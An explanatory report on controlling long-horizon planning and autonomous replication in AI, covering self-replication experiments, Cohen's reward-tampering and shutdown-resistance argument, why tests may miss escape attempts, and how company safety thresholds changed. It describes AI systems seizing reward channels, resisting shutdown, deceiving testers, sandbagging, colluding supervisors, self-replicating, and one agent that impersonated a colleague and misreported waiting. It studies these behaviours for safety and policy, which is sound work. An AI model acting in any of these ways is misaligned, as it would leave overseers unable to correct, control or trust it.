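# Controlling long-horizon planning and autonomous replication in AI models

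## What long-horizon planning and autonomous replication are

Long-horizon planning is an AI system's ability to pursue a goal through many connected steps or over a long time. Autonomous replication is its ability to set up a working copy of itself on other hardware without human help. Researchers often mention the two together when they discuss loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably correct an AI system or shut it down. Neither ability is harmful in itself. A system that can complete an entire software project is commercially valuable, and copying files between computers is routine. The concern is what a system might do with both abilities, and people who have thought about this for years still disagree on how serious it is.

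### Models, weights and agents

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions. They take in text, images or sound and produce an output that depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, an automatic procedure compares the model's output with examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference.

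Anyone who has the weights needs only hardware and some fairly standard software to run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release.

Reinforcement learning usually comes late in training. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score, called the reward, is part of the training process, and the method works whether or not the model represents it internally.

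An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) described the basic loop, which has changed little since. A surrounding program, called the scaffolding, sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes out the action it selects, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model sees at the next step. The loop repeats until the task ends or something breaks.

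### Two meanings of "long-horizon"

Writers use "long-horizon" to mean either that a model can complete long tasks or that its objective includes results far in the future. These two properties are easy to confuse.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on keeping track of earlier events, respecting the dependencies between steps, or recovering from trouble along the way. They do not define it by the number of steps, because a struggling agent can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was and then download it. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run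 lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but the agent made only two changes to anything outside itself.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sidesteps the problem by measuring tasks in human labour. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure, which goes by the name of time horizon. The researchers pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each one takes. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the curve has roughly this form:

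P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half. A two-hour time horizon therefore means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It does not mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours, and agents typically finish such tasks several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the parts of a long task must depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one in parallel.

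The optimisation horizon is a different kind of quantity. It is how far into the future the results count in what people train or build a system to maximise. In reinforcement learning one can read it off the objective. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, set out the ordinary version, in which the training procedure favours actions that maximise the expected value of

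*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

up to the end of the task. Each *r* is the reward at one step, starting with the present one, and γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its face value. With γ at 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003%. Set γ to zero and only the immediate reward is left, a case that researchers call myopic.

A system can have a long time horizon without a long optimisation horizon, and vice versa. Suppose a model is trained to move a company's customer records to a new database, a job that would take a skilled engineer two weeks. An expert scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the job, and later outcomes don't affect the score. The model might well finish the migration. Its time horizon would be long, but its optimisation horizon would be a single step, because the expert supplied the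 foresight. A crude program whose objective counts the state of those records every day for the next ten years, but which can't get past the first error message, has a very long optimisation horizon and almost no time horizon.

An AI model can also understand the future without having an objective that depends on it. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast in 2024, Michael Cohen, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a design for an agent in a sealed room whose reward stops counting before the door opens. If it were intelligent enough, the agent could predict how its actions would affect the world outside, but its objective would give it no reason to influence that world.

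So the two are separable in principle, but it is less clear whether they are separate in the systems that companies build. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, thought that reinforcement learning on tasks with many sequential steps would probably produce long-term objectives by default. The forum essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* goes further. It argues that hitting a distant target requires steering back towards it after every surprise, and that a system that reliably does this already behaves as if it wants the target. This claim about behaviour could hold even for the model in the database example, but it leaves open how far such "wanting" would extend beyond the finished job.

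The proposal in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) concerns the optimisation horizon. It uses the term "long-term planning agent" (LTPA) for systems designed to choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long time.

### Replication and the things it resembles

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines replication as an AI system creating, on its own, "a running, separated copy of itself" with the same functions, on a device that it can reach. "Running" means that the copy can respond to new instructions, so files stored on a disk don't count. "Separated" means that the copy keeps working if the original stops. The same functions include the ability to make a further copy.

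The separation requirement explains why Pan and colleagues worked mainly with open-weight models. An agent that calls a model on its developer's servers could copy its scaffolding to a thousand machines, but every copy would stop working if the developer switched off the servers.

Exfiltration, which means copying a model's weights out of its developer's custody, is a related problem. Stolen weights may sit on a hard drive with no hardware to run them, and an open-weight model can replicate onto a second machine without any theft. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) treats exfiltration as one component of replication, alongside adaptation to the new surroundings. Kinniment and colleagues left it out of their definition so that the definition would still be useful after a leak or a theft. That seems the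 better choice when anyone can download capable weights.

Kinniment and colleagues define a broader capability, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). A system capable of ARA can make money, turn money into computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy is failing and try another. A model that copies itself onto a server that a researcher has prepared meets Pan and colleagues' definition but is still far from ARA, which would at least require it to pay for the server itself.

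Autonomous replication by an AI agent differs from the spread of an ordinary computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without help. Worms have done this for decades without AI. A worm's author chooses its methods in advance, so it stops spreading when people repair the flaws it exploits. An agent could in principle work out a new method when the old one fails. An agent is also harder to move because its model is much larger. A worm can be smaller than a photograph file, while the largest models that Pan and colleagues tested have 123 billion weights, which take up roughly 246 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and need specialised chips to run at a useful speed.

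AI that improves AI differs from replication because it produces a better system rather than more copies of the same one. Engineers can use a model to help train its successor, for example, without any copy of the model leaving their organization. But the two topics overlap, and Kinniment and colleagues include a system's ability to improve itself in their definition of ARA. They warn that a large population of copies could spend its money on fine-tuning itself or even on training more advanced successors.

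### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do if it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both among the conditions for loss of control, along with a setting that gives the system the access and opportunity to cause harm.

Experiments do not always separate a model's ability from its inclination. When the models that Kinniment and colleagues tested refused a task, the researchers replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing a plan and let the run continue. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but because it overrides refusals, it cannot measure inclination. A model might also have the inclination without the ability, for example if it tried to copy itself every time it came across a shutdown notice but always failed.

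Capability and propensity also require different evidence. One clean success is enough to show that a model can do something. A claim about propensity needs many runs in conditions that resemble real use, without instructions that point towards the behaviour. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the two are sometimes hard to separate. A model that sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on a test of ability, looks incapable because of its propensity.

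### Why the two abilities are paired

Planning may give a system a motive to prevent its own shutdown, depending on its optimisation horizon, which is how far into the future its objective counts results. If the horizon is long, a system switched off tomorrow would lose all the later results, so a plan that prevents the shutdown scores better than one that allows it. Carlsmith made this point about power in general, arguing that an agent with long-term objectives has reason to keep resources that an agent with short-term objectives would be more likely to give up after using them.

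Planning also supplies the skill to replicate. The time horizon matters because replication is a long task, and an agent that loses track of what it is doing after ten steps will not complete it. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, the agent had to gain access to the target machine, transfer its files, get the model running there and start the program around it, while dealing with missing software and other obstacles.

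Once a model has copied itself to other machines, it can no longer be shut down from one place. An agent that plans far ahead may have strong reasons to resist shutdown, but if it runs only on one company's servers, the company can still cut the power. If independent copies are running on other people's machines, someone has to find them all. Kinniment and colleagues added that the danger from such a system is much harder to bound, because one has to consider what it could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

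The two do not always occur together, though. A person can provide the motive by telling a model to spread, in which case the model's own objective hardly matters. Something with no objective at all can also be very hard to remove once it has started spreading.

### Origins

The idea of a machine that copies itself is older than the field of AI. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper how a machine could build another of its own kind. His machine carries a description of itself, which it follows to build a new machine and then copies into that machine, so that the new machine can do the same.

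In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, accidentally gave a practical demonstration of self-replication when he released a worm onto the early internet. A design mistake caused it to infect the same machines repeatedly until they became extremely slow. The usual estimate is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those then connected. Morris had apparently not meant to do damage, and the program had no real goals.

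AI researchers formally addressed the subject in the 2017 Asilomar principles, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis. One principle calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. No system was then close to doing this. Kinniment and colleagues ran the first tests of such abilities in language-model agents in 2023.

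### Five views on what to do

Cohen and colleagues argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because tests are unlikely to reveal whether such a system would escape control. Others would let development continue but set capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Farquhar and colleagues propose changing the training so that a system never learns to pursue results that its overseers cannot foresee. Computer security specialists would rather harden machines, networks and cloud services, so that a model trying to spread has few places where it can run. Some critics think the real danger comes from neither long-horizon planning nor autonomous replication.

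These people differ in temperament and in how much risk they will accept, but much of their disagreement is about facts. They dispute whether planning further ahead makes a model resist control, and whether anyone can measure long-horizon ability well enough to write a limit around it. They also disagree about how close current models are to copying themselves without help, and whether an escaped copy would survive long enough to do serious harm. Finally, they differ on whether any limit could hold while agents are profitable and anyone can download the weights of a capable model.

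## The case for not building capable long-term planners

The strictest of the five views is that developers should not build certain systems at all. Michael Cohen set it out in *Science* on 5 April 2024 with Noam Kolt, Gillian Hadfield, Berkeley computer science professor Stuart Russell, and Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks. They predict that a sufficiently capable long-term planner would try to escape human control, and they think safety tests would probably miss this. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne had worked out much of the reasoning behind the prediction in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022).

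### How an agent could learn to tamper with its reward

The 2022 paper is mainly about reinforcement learning agents. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is always right, so the usual worry about measuring the wrong thing does not arise.

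The agent has to work out what brings reward, and at least two explanations fit its past experience. Its reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number that the camera sees. These numbers have always matched, so the agent needs an experiment to tell the explanations apart. If it puts a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera, the reward follows the paper. This rules out the designers' explanation, and the agent can then get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

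One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent would also have to receive this message through some physical signal, such as a button. It could then settle on a slightly longer explanation, in which reward equals whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Still, he thought such measures might eventually make the unwanted explanation too complicated for an agent to consider, and said he would like people to look into it.

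Putting a piece of paper in front of a camera is not catastrophic in itself, but people would notice and switch the agent off. An agent that maximises reward over a long period would therefore do better by making sure that they can't. It could keep improving its defences indefinitely. Raising the chance of uninterrupted reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999% is still a gain, even if it takes a system for deflecting comets, because the objective doesn't penalise energy use. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen describes the result as an "ever-more-secure fortress" around the agent's sensors, which would leave people without the energy to grow food. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

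### When seizing the reward pays

An agent's optimisation horizon can determine whether it gets more reward from honest work or from taking over the channel that delivers its reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work earns 1 unit per step, while seizing the channel takes five steps without reward and then earns 2 units per step. Over *N* steps, honest work earns *N* and seizing the channel earns 2(*N* − 5), which is larger only when *N* is more than 10. If the objective counts only the first eight steps, honest work earns 8 units and seizing the channel earns 6.

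Now remove the end date and discount future rewards by a factor γ per step. The totals become

honest work: 1 / (1 − γ)

seizing the channel: 2γ⁵ / (1 − γ)

Seizing is worth more than honest work when 2γ⁵ is greater than 1, that is, when γ is above about 0.87. At γ = 0.8, honest work is worth 5 and seizing about 3.3. At γ = 0.99, honest work is worth 100 and seizing about 190.

The attempt might also fail. If people respond by switching the agent off for good, then at γ = 0.99 the agent needs a better than 53% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile. Good monitoring could therefore keep a far-sighted agent working honestly for a long time. But its objective would stay the same, and the attempt would become worthwhile once the agent was skilled enough to expect to succeed. Cohen made a similar point in an interview. He doubted that moderately advanced agents would show a milder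 version of the problem, because an agent that can't prevent its own shutdown has little to gain from doing anything that looks bad.

### What the argument assumes

The conclusion rests on six assumptions, and Cohen was open about where they can fail.

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. A program that has learned one narrow task may do it well without forming any, and then the argument doesn't apply.
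2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost. Cohen has designed an agent that breaks this assumption on purpose. He has also worked on pessimistic agents, which judge a plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. Some hypothesis predicts a bad result for almost any drastic new plan, so such an agent would tend to stick to familiar ones.
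3. The intended explanation of reward does not start out far more plausible than the unwanted one. For a chess program it does. "Winning brings reward" is much simpler than a theory about a planet, a computer and a score that someone could alter, so the program would spend no effort on testing the theory.
4. Experiments are cheap compared with the rewards at stake. For an agent that counts only its next five rewards they are expensive, because a test uses up much of the period that matters.
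5. Some course of action open to the agent really would give it lasting control of its reward. Cohen's design for an agent in a sealed room is an attempt to make this false.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent at any contest it is possible to win. If people could reliably defeat a smarter adversary, the agent might try to take control and fail.

The assumption about competing explanations looks the hardest to check, because it concerns how much weight a trained network gives each explanation before it has any evidence for or against them. Cohen argues that an agent doing general work in the real world needs a detailed model of computers, cameras and people anyway, so the hypothesis that reward depends on the camera adds almost no complexity.

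The researcher Alex Turner has raised a different objection, that reward shapes an agent during training but need not be what the agent pursues. One of the interviewers compared this to breeding dogs by picking the best of each litter, where the breeder selects for a trait without ever rewarding a dog for it. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but many people use contraception.

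Cohen answered that an agent dropped into a series of unfamiliar video games has to read the score to find out what each game requires. It must therefore treat something it observes as evidence about its goal, and it can tamper with that observation whether or not anyone calls it reward. He thought evolution was a slow optimiser that could only try things out on real lives, while a training algorithm can also use imagined situations. His answer is more convincing for agents that keep learning what people want while they work than for agents whose aims are fixed by the end of training.

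### Why tests might not reveal the danger

In the *Science* article, Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general, which they say have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control. Cohen accepts that harmless and even "magnificent" long-term planners could exist, but says nobody knows how to make one that would stay under human control even if it could escape.

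To test whether an agent would take an opportunity to escape, testers have to offer it one. A real opportunity is dangerous because the agent might succeed, and a fake one is informative only if the agent believes it is real. An agent that recognises the test has a strong reason to behave well, since it will reach the real world only by passing. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen said that a method of tricking agents could work on the most advanced systems for years, and be supported by hundreds of papers, without giving us any evidence about the first agent that recognises the test. Experiments can measure how often current models recognise tests, but the argument concerns more capable ones.

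This is a strong argument against relying on tests of propensity. It is weaker against tests of capability, because testers can ask an agent to demonstrate a skill without staging an escape, although the agent might hide what it can do. The proposal itself depends on someone working out which capabilities would make an escape possible.

Developers might instead use other AI systems as supervisors, with each one overseeing a slightly stronger one. Cohen thinks this fails if the supervisors also maximise reward, because the strongest agent could offer each supervisor the most reward that supervisor can register, which is more than people can offer. The supervisors would only have to raise no alarm, which they could do without conspiring. He does not have this worry about supervisors that only imitate people.

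Another common precaution is to limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from an earlier version that only predicts human behaviour, usually by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. This divergence measures how much evidence the new model's actions would give that they did not come from the old one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that such a limit would restrain an advanced agent.

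The proof considers an ideal imitator that keeps many hypotheses about the people it imitates. It favours simple hypotheses by halving a hypothesis's initial weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. Any hypothesis about how people act can be extended with the clause "until some unprecedented event happens, and after that they maximise reward". If the clause adds Δ bits, the longer hypothesis keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original, because the two make identical predictions until the event. An agent can therefore wait for such an event and then switch to maximising reward, incurring a total penalty of at most about Δ bits.

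Maximising a sum of rewards takes very little code, so Δ can be small. More human data raises Δ as the simple events get used up, but extremely slowly. The researchers also trained an agent with this kind of penalty, using the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the base model, and found that the agent exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

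### What the law would prohibit

Cohen proposes legally defining a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to prefer whichever plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long period. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon.

A system that met the definition would be illegal only if it were also "dangerously capable", which the law would presume from the resources used to train it. Regulators would list the capabilities that would let an agent escape control, estimate the resources needed to produce them, and prohibit long-term planners trained with at least that much. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) points out that the only specific measure the *Science* article suggests is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Cohen calls this measure crude. When asked for a figure, he suggested ten to the power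 of "20 something", or perhaps "30 something", depending on how the next few years went.

Anyone could build a planner with any horizon below the limit, but nobody could do so above it, however careful the company, until researchers found a way to verify that such an agent was safe. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, whatever their size, because improving the imitation makes a system more like a person, not much better than a person at pursuing a goal. He concedes that someone might retrain a strong imitator to pursue another objective and unlock abilities that imitation had left unused.

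Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production to prevent unlawful development. The most obvious resource to control is computing hardware. In the interview, Cohen suggested that the United States could restrict exports to countries with which it doesn't expect to reach a reliable agreement, and sign verifiable treaties with others. As a smaller first step, he suggested requiring large companies to disclose more about their safety tests. He was not sure that a law strong enough to solve the problem was politically feasible yet.

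### Red lines on replication

Other proposals would prohibit autonomous replication directly, whatever a system's planning horizon. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a list of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. One of the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without a person's explicit approval and help. This covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. A second statement from the same series, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own governments that their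 systems will not cross such lines.

The Beijing statement rules out the ability to self-replicate, while the World Economic Forum (2025) rules out a behaviour, giving "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line. Pan and colleagues have reported self-replication by systems built on open-weight models, so the Beijing statement, read literally, would already rule out software that anyone can assemble. The behavioural version is easier for a developer to satisfy, but a regulator may learn of a violation only after the copy is running. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, concerns design. It would bar developers from designing systems so that they can self-replicate or resist shutdown, and would require a review before anyone develops a highly autonomous system whose controllability is in doubt.

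In September 2025 more than 200 prominent politicians and scientists, including 10 Nobel laureates, signed the *Global call for AI red lines*. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. It suggests autonomous replication as a candidate but does not commit its signatories to any particular line. A year later the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). That month three civil society groups pressed for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

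### Limiting unsupervised operation

Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, shares the worry about long-term planners but thinks that training compute is a poor way to identify them. Much of an agent's planning ability can come from computation it does while running, such as searching through many possible plans before acting. Regulators would have trouble limiting that computation because several people can run the same agent in parallel, one run can reuse results stored by another, and running is hard to separate from training when an agent keeps learning.

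Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human intervention, and raise that limit in small steps. For example, regulators could allow sequences of 100 actions once there is enough evidence that every sequence of 99 carries very low risk. The limit might cover only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and not the agent's internal reasoning. Developers would file a description of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and how they measure it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent would keep count and stop at the limit, and developers who broke the rules would face penalties.

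One advantage of counting actions is that an inspector can do it without knowing anything about how a model was trained. The evidence for safety is weaker. Osogami notes that an agent could behave harmlessly until a set date, in which case a clean record over 99 actions would be little evidence that the hundredth is safe. Stopping for human approval also doesn't shorten the optimisation horizon if rewards after the pause still count. He suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that it either finishes in time or shuts down. This would come closer to removing the incentive. He has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance, and he presents the scheme as a baseline for further work.

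### Is the class too vague to ban?

Critics can fairly ask how long is "long" and how capable is "sufficiently capable". An airline's scheduling software arguably meets the definition of a long-term planning agent, since it picks plans by how well they will serve the company over a whole season. The capability condition excludes it, because nobody trains scheduling software with enough compute to worry about. Laws also often set thresholds on continuous quantities, as with speed limits, and a somewhat arbitrary threshold can still be clear enough to obey.

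Cohen answers that the boundary will be too broad and that people should accept this for now. The ban would stop some harmless systems, but research into which agents would try to escape could narrow it later. He doesn't expect anyone to draw a tight boundary soon, and he thinks waiting for one would be too dangerous. Companies may not accept an over-broad ban, given how much money they make from agents.

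The definition works well for an agent built from scratch by reinforcement learning, because an inspector can find the discount factor and the point at which rewards stop counting in the training code. Language models are harder to classify. In the 2024 interview Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but strong mainly because they imitate human text. Developers have relied more heavily on reinforcement learning since then, so the exemption for imitators now covers less than it did.

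A more serious problem is that the definition depends on what the designers intended. If Carlsmith is right that training on tasks with many steps tends to produce long-term objectives, a company could build a long-term planner without meaning to, and a law about design might not cover it. One response is a proposal by Josh Joseph and Seán Boddy, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), to measure an agent's degree of agency from its internal representations and set hard limits on it. The measurements would detect unintended planners, provided they stay reliable in systems more capable than the ones used to develop them.

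A milder rule would make classification mistakes less serious. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) suggests a threshold of agency above which the law could bar a system from sectors such as energy, finance, health care and the military. A developer whose harmless system was wrongly classified as above the threshold would lose some customers but could keep the system. However, the rule would not stop anyone from building a dangerous planner, and Cohen argues that by the time one is built, it may already be too late.

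## The case for testing models and tying safeguards to the results

The largest AI companies follow a more permissive rule than Cohen proposes. They keep building more capable models, but they name certain dangerous abilities in advance, test for them, and promise specific safeguards for any model that has them. This is usually called a conditional, or "if-then", commitment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the research blog of the governance institute GovAI.

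### How a conditional commitment works

Anthropic (2026) gives the example that if a model knows enough biology to help someone create a dangerous weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were still well short of every threshold, or if they had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were already in place.

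A test has to give warning before a model gains the ability being tested, because models can improve a lot between rounds of testing. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests every three months and a safety margin of a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records in its change log that in 2024 the company moved to testing every six months and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. It thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise margin.

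The approach has had at least one clear success. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include programs that check requests and answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop these safeguards.

### Why defenders prefer it to a ban

The best argument for conditional commitments is probably that nobody can write good rules for dangers that have not appeared yet. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs. They now browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions. A policy of testing for new abilities and responding to them can adapt to such changes more easily than a fixed list of prohibited systems.

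A test also measures the worrying ability more directly than training compute does, which is the measure Cohen's proposal uses. A compute limit would stop a harmless model trained with a lot of compute and might let through a dangerous one trained with less. OpenAI argued in its first framework, published in December 2023, that developers need science-based ways to decide when it is safe to proceed.

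One company can also adopt a conditional commitment without waiting for a law or a treaty. Anthropic hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. It has since become more doubtful about acting alone, and argues in the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument against pausing unilaterally doesn't apply to Cohen's proposal, which would bind everyone.

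The companies do not rule out limits altogether. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

All of this depends on tests giving clear results, and they often don't. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

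### How the thresholds changed

The three best-known frameworks all originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, but none of the companies kept it there. The table compares the earlier and later rules and includes two other changes that Anthropic made in February 2026. Its wording comes from the companies' policies, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and from Williams and Freund's comparison.

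| Date | Subject | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic on replication | Triggers stricter safeguards | A "checkpoint" that prompts more testing |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind on replication | A critical capability level | No such level |
| April 2025 | OpenAI on replication | Tracked category, which can block a release | Research category, which can't |
| February 2026 | Anthropic on replication | Checkpoint | No threshold |
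| February 2026 | Anthropic on AI research | A model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | A model can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic on pausing | A commitment "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally |

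To explain the first change, Anthropic wrote in its log that it had included replication in 2023 to have "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". A year later, it believed that replication at the levels it had first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. This would be a good reason to raise the threshold, but version 3.0 has no replication threshold, and its announcement gives no specific reason for the omission. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, which also has no replication threshold, as its current policy.

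Anthropic's policy still includes a threshold for autonomy. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The worry is that such a system could sabotage the training or testing of its successors. When a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report describing the model's abilities and tendencies and the company's monitoring.

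OpenAI's more general reason was that its 2025 framework tracks a risk only if it is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement qualified. Replication went into a second list of research categories, which The Decoder describes as emerging risks that are less well understood. That list also includes long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without direction. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that concealing capabilities, evading safeguards and preventing shutdown are on it too. The second list, which cannot delay a launch, therefore contains most of the abilities that matter for loss of control.

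Requiring a risk to be measurable is awkward because a danger is no smaller when nobody has a good test for it, though the requirement makes sense for a company that wants a threshold it can apply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected along these lines in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complaining that OpenAI was downgrading key risk areas and covering only threats that it could name and measure.

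Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework changed in a similar way. The May 2024 version had a "critical capability level" for a model that could gain resources and use them to keep extra copies of itself running on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped this level and added levels for "instrumental reasoning", which concern whether a model could undermine human control. In September 2025 the company extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. Such interference is closer to the underlying worry than replication is, but it is harder to test for.

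None of these thresholds limits the optimisation horizon, the property that Cohen would regulate. The frameworks cover what a model can do, and sometimes whether it would deceive people, but a developer may train the model on rewards however far in the future the developer chooses.

### The move to thresholds for AI-accelerated research

Concern shifted from replication toward AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic added a threshold for this ability in October 2024, in the same revision that made replication a checkpoint, because it worried that research might advance too quickly for anyone to evaluate the new risks. The two abilities overlap, since a company that uses thousands of copies of a model as researchers has something like a population of replicating agents, except that it runs them on purpose and can switch them off.

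Anthropic's current policy counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The pace must be double both the fastest extended pace the company has seen without much help from AI and the pace it would expect without such help.

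"Doubling" here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and better methods make each unit of compute three times as effective, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. If compute still triples, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement in methods.

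The speed-up in researchers' work has to be even larger, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If output depends equally on labour and experiments, growing with the square root of each, tripling it on the same hardware takes nine times the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a similar model and gets a range of about four to nine. She suggests that the current figure at Anthropic may be around ten, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. These rough estimates suggest that a company will reach this threshold only after AI has transformed its research.

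Anthropic came close to the threshold during 2026. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

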